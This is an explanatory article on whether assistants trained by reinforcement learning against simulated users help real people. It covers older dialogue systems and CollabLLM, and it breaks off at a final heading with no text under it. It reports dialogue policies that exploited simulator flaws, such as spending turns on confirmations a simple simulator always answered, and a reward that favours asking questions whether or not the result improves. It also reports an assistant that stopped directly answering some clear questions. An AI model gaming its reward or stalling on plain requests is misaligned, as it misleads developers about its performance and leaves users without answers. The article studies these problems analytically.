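# Do assistants trained on simulated users help real people?

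## How is an assistant trained on simulated users, and what would count as helping real ones?

A simulated user is a computer program that produces the user's side of a conversation, so that developers can train or test a conversational assistant without people. Researchers began building such programs in the late 1990s for spoken dialogue systems, such as those that book flights by telephone. They now build them for assistants based on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The training method in both periods is reinforcement learning. The assistant tries different behaviours, a scoring procedure gives each conversation a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes the behaviour that led to higher rewards more likely. The assistant's rule for choosing what to say or do next is called its policy.

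Learning by trial and error takes more conversations than people can readily supply. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning of dialogue management* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) reports that one research group of the time worked with about 10⁸⁷ possible dialogue states, while the available collections of annotated conversations typically held about a thousand dialogues. Recordings also contain no answers to anything else the system might have said. A simulated user responds to any move, as often as needed. Whether improvements made this way transfer to real people needs separate evidence, because no person takes part in the training conversations.

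### The training loop

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used a version of the loop typical of current work. They started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and had a language model summarise what each person had wanted, for example to make a text more concise. This summary is the hidden goal, which is given to the simulated user but not to the assistant.

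The simulated user then writes an opening message, the assistant replies, and the two alternate until the simulated user ends the conversation or five exchanges have passed. The assistant sees only the conversation so far. Real assistants are in a similar position, because people seldom say everything they want in their first message.

After the conversation ends, two language models each score it from 0 to 10, using the transcript and the hidden goal. The average is the reward.

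The last step adjusts the policy by comparing conversations. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which an assistant being trained to ask questions holds 32 separate conversations about the same task. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each conversation's reward. If the average is 0.5, a conversation that earned 0.8 gets a value of +0.3, and the algorithm makes every word the assistant produced in it slightly more likely. A conversation that earned 0.4 gets −0.1, and the assistant's words in it become slightly less likely. Each training step covers eight tasks, so a full run of 300 steps takes 76,800 conversations, compared with 456 in the same researchers' trial with people.

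No one tells the assistant which of its questions was useful, so it learns to ask useful questions only because conversations that contain them tend to end better than the ones they are compared with. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested finer schemes that assign credit turn by turn. One of them credits each turn with the rewards from that point on, with later rewards counting for less, so an early question gets a share of the progress it made possible. For the conversation as a whole, the paper compared a plain sum of the rewards with a sum that discounts later rewards and so favours faster progress. It found that the dependence on how the whole conversation was scored was greater than the dependence on how credit was divided among turns.

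### Who plays the user

The oldest of the three designs in common use is the agenda-based simulator, which follows hand-written rules and a list of things still to be said. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues gave it its standard form in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. The program starts with a goal, such as finding a bar that serves beer, and some facts to find out, such as the address. It puts the things to tell and ask in a stack, with a goodbye at the bottom. On each turn it says one or more items from the top, and after each reply from the system it may add new ones. The process also involves chance, and *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes the method as a probabilistic framework that the literature often mislabels as rule-based. The design doesn't need a large collection of conversations, but somebody has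 to foresee the awkward cases and write rules for them.

A role-playing simulator is a general language model instructed to act as a user with a given goal. Suh and colleagues used the line "You are role-playing as a human USER". This kind of simulator is the most common choice today because it needs no data from people. Its weakness comes from the model's earlier training as an assistant. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) had simulated users ask an assistant a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was playing a user who did not know the answer, but it tried to answer its own question in about 61% of cases. Role-playing models also rarely ended a conversation where the real user had ended it.

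As a remedy, Naous and colleagues proposed a fine-tuned simulator, a language model trained further on messages that real users wrote. Ordinary assistant training teaches a model to write the assistant's next message. They instead used 343,951 WildChat conversations to train a model to write the user's next message, given a summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far, and to stop when the user had stopped. On the same set of mathematics and programming tasks, a GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when the fine-tuned simulator did.

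A simulated user can lower an assistant's score by imitating a user badly, so the lower figure is not necessarily the more realistic one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks, with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with role-playing simulators, which were more polite and volunteered more information. It did worse with the four specialised simulators, including the one from Naous and colleagues, than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the small models' trouble following complicated instructions. The newer *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) tries to fix that problem by training a fine-tuned simulator further with reinforcement learning,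 rewarding it both for keeping to the goal and for natural language. None of these figures shows which simulator is better for training assistants. Showing that requires a trial in which people use the resulting assistants, like the one Suh and colleagues ran for role-playing and fine-tuned simulators.

### Where the reward comes from

Some tasks leave a result that a program can check. In τ-bench, the set of airline and retail tasks that Zhou's group used, the assistant changes records in a database. To pass, the assistant must leave the database identical to the one correct outcome, and its replies must contain the information the customer needed (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). M R and colleagues built a check for a looser task, describing a picture. They removed a known number of details from a full description and let the assistant ask about what was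 missing. The reward was the share of removed details that reappeared in the assistant's final version, so recovering seven out of ten earned 0.7. A language model did the checking, but it only had to answer questions such as "Is the car red?"

A cover letter or a piece of advice usually has no correct record to compare it with, so developers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the conversation or its result in place of a person. Both judges in Suh's loop are LLM judges. Some methods combine several measures, such as CollabLLM, a 2025 training method whose reward combines task performance with efficiency and engagement over several simulated turns.

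Either source can pull training away from what users want. An assistant can learn to suit a particular judge's tastes, so Suh and colleagues used different judges for part of their later evaluation. Judges also tend to be generous. GPT-5.1 rated the τ-bench assistant as more human than the people who had talked to it did, by 55% of the rating scale. The database check has a reputation for strictness, but it also disagreed with users in both directions. Zhou and colleagues found that people considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and a third of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Users may be wrong in some of these cases, since they cannot see the database, and known faults in the benchmark's tasks may explain others.

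### The best policy for a simulator can be a poor one for people

In reinforcement learning, the environment's transition function determines what happens after each action. In a conversation, the user does this by responding to the assistant. Training therefore looks for the policy with the highest average reward given how the simulated user responds, without accounting for how real people would have responded.

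In an invented example, a user sends an unclear request. If the assistant answers at once, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it asks a question first, it succeeds 90% of the time when the user answers and 30% of the time when the user gives up. If p is the share of users who answer, asking first has a success rate of 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.

| Share of users who answer | Success when asking | Success when answering at once | Gain from asking |
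|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (the simulated users) | 87% | 60% | +27 points |
| 60% | 66% | 60% | +6 points |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 40% (the real users) | 54% | 60% | −6 points |

Training on these simulated users produces an assistant that asks questions before answering, with an apparent gain of 27 points. Real users would do 6 points worse with this assistant than with one that answers at once. The training algorithm works correctly, and a better one would only make the assistant ask questions more consistently.

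Asking breaks even when 50% of users answer, and that threshold matters more than the simulator's accuracy as such. If 60% of real users had answered, the simulated figure of 95% would still have been badly wrong, but asking would have been the right policy and 6 points of the gain would have remained. A list of differences between simulated and real users is therefore weak evidence on its own that training will fail, because a difference matters when it changes which policy is best.

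The example also treats users as interchangeable. If the assistant could tell from the first message which 40% of people would answer, it could ask only them and succeed 72% of the time, more often than with either fixed policy. It can learn to tell who will answer only if the simulated users differ from one another and give the same signs as real ones. Suh and colleagues describe role-playing simulators as close to deterministic, which leaves few such differences to learn from. M R and colleagues added some variety with an impatient simulated user, who stops after a randomly drawn number of questions and on average answers about two thirds of them. That number doesn't depend on how good the questions are, though real people may well stay longer when the questions are better.

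An early real case resembles the invented one. In a 2006 survey, Schatzmann and colleagues described dialogue strategies that researchers had trained with three different simulators for flight booking. All the learned strategies asked for every missing item at once, including the airline and the choice of window or aisle seat, and the simulated users supplied everything. The strategies learned to do this because none of the simulators had a good model of how cooperative people are. Schatzmann and colleagues predicted that the strategies would perform much worse with people. They also recommended what is now known as a cross-simulator test, in which an assistant faces a simulated user other than the one it trained with, and showed that strategies from a poor simulator failed on better ones. Such a test cannot catch a flaw that all the simulators share, such as the poor model of cooperativeness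 here.

A developer also can't correct simulated scores by subtracting a fixed amount, because simulation can underestimate success on some tasks and overestimate it on others. Seshadri and colleagues ran τ-bench retail tasks with participants in the United States. On tasks where the assistant had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. Each difficulty level had only three tasks, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

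### What would count as help

Studies with people use three kinds of measure. An experience measure is what users say about the conversation or its product. In the trial by Suh and colleagues, the 283 participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the one they preferred. A process measure is the time or effort a conversation takes, such as the minutes M R and colleagues recorded for each round. A result measure rates the outcome independently of the user's opinion. In M R's trial, people tried to recreate a picture they could see, and software computed how closely the generated image resembled it.

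User ratings can fail to reflect whether a task succeeded. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, users gave almost the same ratings for efficiency and overall quality to conversations that passed the database check and conversations that failed it. Process measures are ambiguous without a result measure, because a conversation can be short either because the assistant was quick or because the user gave up. The weakness of result measures is that somebody must set the standard in advance. For example, resemblance to a given picture is a fair test when the user's task is to reproduce it, but a doubtful one when the user is still deciding what they want.

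To show that training on simulated users helps people, a trial needs to assign participants to assistants at random, or randomise the order if everyone uses both. The assistants should differ only in their training, so the natural comparison is with the initial model, the same assistant before it practised with simulated users, under the same instructions and in the same interface. Otherwise, a longer prompt or a larger model could account for the gain. The trial also needs to measure results, because people could prefer the trained assistant without being better off. To credit a particular simulator rather than extra training alone, researchers also need an assistant trained in the same way with a different simulator.

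Qian and colleagues report that their trained assistants could do better with real users than with simulated ones, and credit the cooperative guidance that people gave. Only five people took part, according to M R and colleagues. The larger problem is that the comparison changes the user but not the assistant, so it doesn't show whether the training helped. An untrained assistant might have gained just as much from the guidance.

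## Did dialogue systems trained in simulation work better for people before language models?

Before large language models, most dialogue systems filled in forms. To find a restaurant, a system collected values for a few slots, such as the type of food and the price range, then searched a database. A separate component, the policy, chose which slot to ask about, whether to check that the system had heard correctly, and when to show results. Researchers could therefore replace the policy without changing the speech recogniser, the voice or the database.

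Researchers seldom tested these systems on people. *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users* (Lemon, Georgila and Henderson, 2006) could cite only one earlier trial of a learned policy with real users. In that trial, a system called NJFun raised task completion from 52% to 64%. But NJFun had learned from conversations with people, and the policy it was compared with made some of its choices at random.

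### TownInfo and the 37% gain

Lemon and colleagues tested TownInfo, a spoken guide to hotels, bars and restaurants. Eighteen people did ten tasks each, such as finding a hotel room in the middle of town at any price. They did five with a policy the researchers wrote by hand and five with a learned policy, and half the people started with each policy.

| Average over 180 conversations | Hand-written policy | Learned policy |
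|---|---|---|
| Tasks that users considered complete | 67.6% | 81.8% |
| System turns | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| User preference (1 to 5) | 2.75 | 2.67 |

The first two differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the third could easily be. The preference score combined three statements, including one that the person would like to use the system regularly. So people reported getting more done in shorter conversations, but they did not report liking the system any better.

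Lemon and colleagues considered this consistent with an earlier result in simulation, where the learned policy had scored 37% higher than its best rival. The two results agree in direction, but their sizes aren't comparable. The 37% comes from Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2005), in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning for Dialogue Policies from COMMUNICATOR data*. The rivals there were four flight-booking systems from COMMUNICATOR, a US research programme, and their scores came from recorded calls with people. The learned policy earned its score with a simulated user built from the same recordings. The scoring rule gave points for filling and confirming slots and subtracted a point for each system action. In the TownInfo trial, a conversation earned 100 points if the user considered the task complete, minus one per system turn. On that scale Lemon and colleagues report a gain of 23.8%,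 from 60.5 to 74.9. (Their own averages for completion and turns imply 52.7 and 70.2, a difference they don't explain.)

A larger problem with citing TownInfo as a success of simulated training is that its policy learned from 697 recorded conversations, not from practice with simulated users. Henderson and colleagues used the simulated user only to test the policy, and left practice in simulation for future work. They found that a version that simply imitated the recorded systems scored best. TownInfo is therefore evidence that a simulated user could pick out a policy that people would do well with, but it doesn't show whether practising with simulated users helps.

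The learned policy also succeeded for reasons fairly specific to this system. It asked people to confirm less often and sometimes skipped a slot, whereas the hand-written policy kept asking about any slot that was still empty, which caused trouble for people whose speech the system recognised badly. Skipping did little harm because the database held only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants, so the worst outcome was a list of six. Lemon and colleagues acknowledge that skipping would be more of a problem with a larger database, and that a designer could write the same behaviour into a better hand-written policy.

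To judge completion, people wrote down the name the system had given them and ticked whether it matched their search. Such judgements can be far too generous. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues tested a telephone guide to about 400 restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. They had trained one of its policies with a simulated user. People rated 85.7% of that policy's 466 conversations successful, but it supplied everything the task required in only 63.7%. They rated 68% of its incomplete conversations successful, compared with 26% for a policy that acted at random. Users seem to have been more lenient when the system behaved sensibly. The stricter measure is also flawed, because it counts a call as a failure if the user forgot to ask for the postcode.

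In the Cambridge figures, an untrained, random policy supplied everything in 17.7% of its 114 conversations, compared with 63.7% for the policy trained in simulation. So the training had taught the system something that people could use. But a random policy is very easy to beat, and a policy carefully designed by hand is a more demanding comparison.

### Why a gain can look larger in simulation

Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, trained a policy on simulated users and then took the same measurements with simulated users and with people. Their system was a music player for cars that had to decide when to stop asking questions, and whether to read the matching songs aloud or list them on a screen. No such system existed yet to collect data from, so they ran a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which six people, called wizards, secretly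 played the part of the system in sessions with 21 users. Rieser and Lemon used the recordings to build two simulated users. They trained the policy on one for about 20,000 conversations and tested it on the other.

The comparison policy imitated the average wizard. In the trial, 17 people each did 12 tasks, six with each policy, while counting objects in a driving simulation. They typed their requests so that speech recognition errors would not affect the comparison.

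| Average per conversation | Imitation, simulated users | Trained, simulated users | Imitation, people | Trained, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System turns | 8.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Items listed on screen | 61.4 | 11.2 | 52.2 | 8.7 |
| Reward | −1,741 | 44 | −628 | 38 |

The trained policy needed 2.5 fewer turns than the imitating policy with simulated users, but only 0.8 fewer with people. The gap shrank because the imitating policy did much better with people, while Rieser and Lemon found no statistically significant difference between the trained policy's results in the two settings on turns, items or reward. Real users tended to start with the most specific thing they knew, which narrowed the search at once. Simulated users worked through the slots in a default order and mostly gave only what the system had asked for. This hurt the imitating policy more because it asked more questions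 before showing anything. The simulations therefore predicted the trained policy's performance well but overstated its advantage over the imitating policy threefold.

Rieser and Lemon summarise the trial with people in their abstract as "almost 18 times more reward". The trained policy averaged 38 points and the other averaged −628, so the first can't be a positive multiple of the second. The figure seems to come from dividing the difference, about 666 points, by 38. The result depends on where the scale has its zero. If every conversation earned an extra 1,000 points, the averages would be 1,038 and 372, and the trained policy would earn 2.8 times as much, without any change in which policy is better or what people experienced in the car.

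Most of the 666-point difference probably comes from the score for lists, which peaks at about 15 items and then falls more and more steeply. Each turn took 20.2 points off the score, so the reduction of 0.8 turns accounts for about 16 points, and nearly all the tasks were completed under both policies. The imitating policy displayed any list of four or more songs, with no upper limit, and once displayed 283 in the simulated tests. A designer could have removed much of the penalty for long lists with a single rule. The imitating policy was also a weak baseline because the researchers found no pattern in when the wizards chose to show results, so they had it show them in 48% of cases to match the frequency in the recordings.

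People rated the ease of the task at 5.51 on a seven-point scale with the trained policy and 4.78 with the other. They also gave the trained policy higher ratings for timing, for both ways of presenting songs and for their willingness to use the system again. All these differences were statistically significant. This is clearer evidence of satisfaction than TownInfo produced, possibly because a list of 50 songs is hard to overlook. Performance on the secondary driving task, the measure closest to a practical benefit for a device meant for drivers, did not differ significantly, although 17 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

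### Choosing words to suit what people know

A system that explains how to set up a broadband connection can refer to a "broadband filter" when the user is an expert, but beginners need a description such as "small white box". In *Adaptive Referring Expression Generation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Janarthanam and Lemon, 2010), the policy controlled only this choice of wording, and the instructions followed a fixed script.

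The researchers derived three kinds of simulated user from just 12 recorded conversations. Novices knew one technical term, intermediate users knew some, and experts knew them all. Simulated users were likely to ask for clarification of difficult terms they didn't know. The reward was the share of references that suited what the user had known at the start. Over about 5,000 conversations, the policy learned to use a few technical terms early on to test the user's knowledge. If the user asked what an ethernet cable was, it then described the ethernet light and the ethernet socket in plain words without waiting for further questions. The hand-written policy it was compared with used the technical term for everything, explained terms on request, and adapted only for the item the user had asked about.

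Thirty-six university students then set up a connection, 17 with the hand-written policy and 19 with the trained one. An experimenter inspected the equipment afterwards and found that the students had made 84.7% of the connections correctly with the hand-written policy and 99.8% with the trained one. Conversations with the trained policy also took about 11% less time. The improvement in correct connections doesn't depend on the students' opinions. Of all the trials in this period, this one is the best evidence that training with simulated users can improve people's results.

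In the trial, a person listened to the students and told the system what they meant, so it never misheard anyone. A finished product would not have this help. The hand-written policy had done best among several in simulation, but its designers had no expert knowledge to draw on, and Janarthanam and Lemon leave open whether the trained policy would beat one written by an expert.

The students rated the two policies about the same, although they had learned how well they had done before they filled in the questionnaire. Only one of the eight questions about the system, on how easy it was to identify objects, showed a significant difference, 3.37 against 2.94 on a four-point scale. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one such result by luck is about one in three. Janarthanam and Lemon suggest that people can't easily judge a system's adaptation when they have used only one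 version. The students also learned about the same number of technical terms with both policies, which is unsurprising because the reward didn't account for learning.

This gain carried over so well from so little data because the simulated users, like real ones, differed in what they knew and showed it by asking for clarification. The simulator was crude in most other respects, but this was the one thing the policy needed to learn.

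### How much depended on the simulated user

The trials so far each used one trained policy, so they can't show what would have happened with a different simulated user. *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) reported the flight-booking experiment mentioned earlier, in which policies trained on a poor simulator failed on better ones. The simplest of the three simulators based its replies only on the system's last action. A policy trained with it scored 129.9 on that simulator, 20% above the best hand-written system in the COMMUNICATOR recordings, but 62.9 on a more sophisticated simulator, far below good hand-written systems.

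The policy had learned to exploit a flaw in the simple simulator, which always answered implicit confirmations. A system confirms something implicitly by mentioning it in passing, as in "flying to Boston", and people often say nothing if the city is right. Because the simple simulator always answered, the policy learned to spend whole turns on these confirmations. With the better simulator, it often got no reply and lost points each turn it waited. Policies trained with the two better simulators did well on the simple one, where all three policies scored about the same. Testing on a poor simulator therefore can't separate good policies from bad ones. No people took part, so the experiment couldn't show which of the policies would have worked for them.

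Thirteen years later, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) added that step in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*. They compared an agenda-based simulator with a small neural network that had learned to write users' sentences from 1,609 recorded conversations about restaurants. On average, policies trained with the agenda-based simulator succeeded 99.5% of the time on that simulator and 45.5% of the time on the neural one. Policies trained with the neural simulator succeeded 94.0% of the time on the agenda-based simulator and 96.6% of the time on the neural one. From each group, they then picked the policy that did best on each simulator, and had people recruited online hold 250 conversations with each of the four policies.

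| Trained with | Chosen for its success on | Success there | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural simulator | Neural simulator | 98.0% | 91.8% |
| Neural simulator | Agenda-based simulator | 99.9% | 93.4% |
| Agenda-based simulator | Neural simulator | 71.5% | 90.0% |
| Agenda-based simulator | Agenda-based simulator | 99.9% | 88.5% |

People had more success with the policies from the neural simulator, but only by about three percentage points on average. The margin of error is roughly 3.6 points either way, so the advantage could be due to chance. Users again judged success themselves. In both groups, the policy chosen on the unfamiliar simulator did better with people than the one chosen on the simulator it had trained with. The cross-simulator test therefore picked the better policy both times, but it greatly overestimated the risk of failure. One policy failed more than a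 quarter of the time on the neural simulator but only a tenth of the time with people. Easier tasks may explain part of that gap, since every restaurant request in the trial with people had an answer.

More training with the same simulator didn't reliably help. In *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues tested two simulator-trained policies on about 400 conversations each with human callers. The policy trained on 10,000 simulated conversations succeeded 93.5% of the time, and the one trained on 100,000 succeeded 91.2% of the time, a drop that chance could explain. A third policy, trained on about 1,000 conversations with people, reached 96.8%. Because users' ratings had been too generous in a 2011 experiment, the researchers trained this policy only on conversations where the user's rating agreed with an objective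 check. The 2011 experiment had no such filter, and learning from people did no better there than simulation. On this task, the better simulator-trained policy succeeded roughly three percentage points less often than the one trained on people, but simulation spared many people from talking to a half-trained system.

### Six simulators and 100 people per system

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) made the broadest comparison of the period in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*. They built six simulated users for restaurant search and trained a dialogue system with each. Three simulators chose their actions using hand-written, agenda-based rules, and the other three had learned to do so from recorded conversations. Their wording came from templates, sentences written by real users, or a neural network. One of the learned simulators used a single network for everything.

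Each system then talked to 100 people, who said whether it had solved their problem, with "partially" counting as half. The table compares their answers with the system's success on the simulator it trained with, which developers usually report, and its average success over all six simulators. Ranks are in brackets.

| Simulator used in training | Solved, according to people | Success on that simulator | Average over all six |
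|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, real users' sentences | 90.6% (1) | 92.5% (5) | 93.5% (1) |
| Rules, generated sentences | 90.4% (2) | 98.0% (2) | 88.2% (2) |
| Learned, real users' sentences | 82.3% (3) | 96.5% (4) | 57.3% (5) |
| Rules, templates | 81.4% (4) | 98.3% (1) | 82.0% (3) |
| Learned, templates | 78.1% (5) | 97.8% (3) | 61.6% (4) |
| Learned, single network | 60.7% (6) | 79.8% (6) | 46.1% (6) |

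A rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For six systems, it is 1 minus 6/210 times the sum of the squared differences between each system's two ranks. For success on the training simulator, the squared differences are 16, 0, 1, 9, 4 and 0, which add up to 30 and give a correlation of about 0.14. For the average over six simulators, they are 0, 0, 4, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 6 and give about 0.83. Success on the training simulator, the usual measure, hardly predicted which system people would find useful, and the average over several simulators was a much better predictor. Leaving each system's own simulator out of its average doesn't change the order.

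Six data points are very few for calculating a correlation. If the orderings were unrelated, a correlation as strong as 0.83 in either direction would still occur about 6% of the time. Without the weakest system, which came last on every measure, the two correlations become −0.5 and 0.7. When Shi and colleagues ran each system on its own simulator a second time, the scores changed slightly, which was enough to change the correlation of 0.14 to −0.09. The answers from people are also uncertain, since the third, fourth and fifth systems are within about four points of one another, with margins of error of five to seven points. It is safest to conclude that a high score on the training simulator is not evidence that a system works well for people, and that scores on several other simulators are probably at least somewhat informative. Researchers have since applied the same kind of test to language-model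 assistants.

The system that people rated highest had one of the lowest scores in training. Its simulator followed the same kind of rules as the rule-based simulator with templates, but used sentences taken from real users, with about twice the vocabulary. This made training harder, and Shi and colleagues think it prepared the system for the variety of real speech. People also couldn't identify a good simulator by reading its conversations. Ten volunteers gave the highest overall mark, 4.74, to the learned simulator with templates, but the system trained on it came fifth. The simulator used to train the top-rated system got 3.74.

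The learned simulators trained worse systems here, whereas the learned simulator did slightly better in the study by Kreyssig and colleagues. One explanation for both results is that a simulator needs to expose the system to the situations it will meet, and either a learned or a rule-based simulator can do that well or badly. Shi's learned simulators followed the main paths in the recordings and seldom asked whether anything else was available. The rule-based simulators were explicitly programmed to ask this, so systems trained with them could respond when real people asked. In Kreyssig's study, the neural simulator behaved in more varied ways than the rule-based one. Rieser and Lemon had applied this idea eight years earlier by training with the more varied of their two simulators and testing with the more realistic one.

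### From filling in forms to open conversation

These systems all worked with a small set of possibilities. The flight-booking policies of 2005 had to handle only 81 states, because each of four slots was unknown, known or confirmed. Rieser and Lemon's simulated users chose among four main kinds of reply, and Shi's among seven. The experimenters gave participants their goals, usually with a known right answer, so a simulated user had to do little more than supply the right values in a plausible order. That is why 12 recorded conversations could be enough for the broadband experiment.

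Success under such conditions is weak evidence that training in simulation will work for open conversation, where nobody can list in advance what users might say. The failures are more informative, because if a policy can exploit a simulated user's unrealistic habit when the only subject is four facts about a flight, an assistant that can write anything has far more room to do the same.

Some of the old failures may have had causes that no longer apply. Systems trained with template-based simulated users were probably held back partly by the narrow range of phrasing, and a language model can phrase a request in many more ways. But a simulated user that never asks for another option, or never hangs up, leaves the same gap in an assistant's training however fluently it writes.

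Form-filling also leaves out people who don't yet know what they want. Kreyssig's simulated users could change their goals, but only when the system reported that no restaurant matched. Someone drafting a letter or asking for advice may change their mind because of what the assistant has just written.

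## Did writers do better with an assistant trained on simulated conversations?

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with simulated users and then had people write documents with it. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and later researchers have copied its trial with people. The paper's starting point is that language models usually learn from ratings of single replies. A clarifying question gives the user nothing yet, so it tends to get a lower rating than an immediate draft, even when the user's answer would have led to a better document.

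### Scoring a reply by what might follow it

CollabLLM scores a reply by continuing the conversation. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user, and it and the assistant go on for up to two more turns. The training program does this three times, since the conversation could develop differently each time. It gives each version a score R:

R = S − min(λN, 1) + J

S measures success at the task. For documents, it is the similarity between the assistant's text and a target article that the simulated user has in mind. The researchers calculate it with BLEU, a measure of how many words and short phrases two texts share.

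N is the length of the conversation in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and λ is the penalty per token. For documents, λ is 0.0001, so a 2,000-token conversation loses 0.2 points. The total penalty can't exceed 1. It favors assistants that give people less to read and write.

J is a mark between 0 and 1 from an LLM judge for how interactive the assistant was. The reward for the reply, which Wu and colleagues call the multiturn-aware reward, is the average of the three scores:

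MR = (R₁ + R₂ + R₃) / 3

In one of the paper's examples, the simulated user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes one immediately, but the program also deletes punctuation and common words, which the user never asked for. CollabLLM first asks which splitting method to use and whether to handle errors. A judge that sees only the first reply rates the finished program higher, but the multiturn-aware reward is higher for the questions because the user's answers lead to a program that passes every test.

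The researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They generated several replies at each point in a conversation and trained the model to favour those with higher rewards. In the last stage, they trained it on its own replies in new simulated conversations.

The judge's instructions define a highly interactive assistant partly as one that "asks all relevant questions". An assistant can therefore earn a higher reward by asking more questions, even if the document doesn't improve.

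### The gains in simulation

Wu and colleagues compared the trained assistant with the initial model and with a prompted baseline, which is the initial model with instructions to ask clarifying questions and offer suggestions. The prompted baseline matters because writing instructions is much cheaper than training. These are the results for 100 target articles:

| Simulated document writing | Initial model | Prompted baseline | Trained assistant |
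|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to target (BLEU, 0 to 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Tokens per conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Interactivity (0 to 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Interactivity accounts for nearly nine tenths of the improvement. In the units of the reward formula, the trained assistant gained about 0.02 over the prompted baseline for similarity, 0.02 for brevity and 0.30 for interactivity. A version trained with a different algorithm reached a similarity of 38.5 with an interactivity of 78, so the most interactive assistant didn't produce the most accurate documents.

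The paper's abstract reports 18.5% higher task performance. That is the average of three relative gains over the prompted baseline: 32.0% in mathematics, 18.2% in programming and 5.1% in document writing. Real people tried the assistant only on writing, where the gain in simulation was smallest.

The training also made the assistant ask more questions in general. On a set of questions about short stories, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it also failed to give a direct answer to 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%.

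Asking questions had little downside in simulation because the simulated user was well prepared to answer. It was instructed to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes, but it also had the full target article and was told to supply any details the assistant asked for. The simulated users in the earlier flight-booking simulators were also cooperative, but this one was explicitly instructed to be.

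### What 201 writers reported

The researchers recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $10 per conversation. Each person received a random document type (a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement) and picked a topic from a list. They wrote the document with one of the three assistants, also assigned at random, without knowing which. They had to complete at least eight exchanges, rating the interaction from 1 to 10 after every three. At the end, they rated the document and the whole interaction.

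According to the abstract, CollabLLM "increases user satisfaction by 17.6%". This matches the percentage-point increase in the share of users who rated their document 9 or 10, from 39.3% with the initial model to 56.9% with CollabLLM. It is therefore not a 17.6% rise in the average rating.

Wu and colleagues give no margins of error or significance tests, and they don't state how many people used each assistant. But each percentage must correspond to a whole number of people, and the only group sizes below 100 that fit are 58 for the trained assistant and 61 for the initial model.

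| Share of participants | Initial model | Trained assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the document at least 8 | 88.5% (54 of 61) | 91.4% (53 of 58) | +2.9 points |
| Rated the document at least 9 | 39.3% (24 of 61) | 56.9% (33 of 58) | +17.6 points |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% (26 of 61) | 63.8% (37 of 58) | +21.2 points |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the threshold. Nearly everyone rated their document at least 8 with either assistant, so the gain at that threshold was only 2.9 points. With groups of this size, the 17.6-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between 5% and 6% of the time. The result for engagement is somewhat stronger, since chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed there only about 2% of the time.

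The averages show a much smaller improvement. The trained assistant's documents received a mean rating of 8.50. Microsoft's blog post *CollabLLM* (2025) puts the assistant's advantage over the better of the two baselines at 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point, a difference between two groups of about 60 people would have a margin of error of roughly 0.36 points. Both advantages are well within that margin, so they are compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit, or slightly worse documents.

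Participants also finished sooner. The trained assistant took 10.4% less time than the initial model and 15.6% less than the prompted baseline. The blog post gives the saving over the faster baseline as 129 seconds, which implies averages of about 18.5 minutes for the trained assistant, 20.7 for the initial model and 21.9 for the prompted baseline. Everyone had to complete eight exchanges, so the trial couldn't show whether an assistant could finish the job in fewer. Much of the saving probably came from shorter exchanges, with less to read and less time waiting for replies. Without a measure of how much individual times varied, we can't tell how likely a two-minute gap would be by chance.

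People took longer with the prompted baseline than with the initial model, although the baseline had used fewer tokens in simulation. Wu and colleagues attribute this to unnecessary questions. One participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". If that explanation is right, training taught the assistant which questions were worth the user's time, which instructions alone had not done.

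### Praise, complaints and instructions to cooperate

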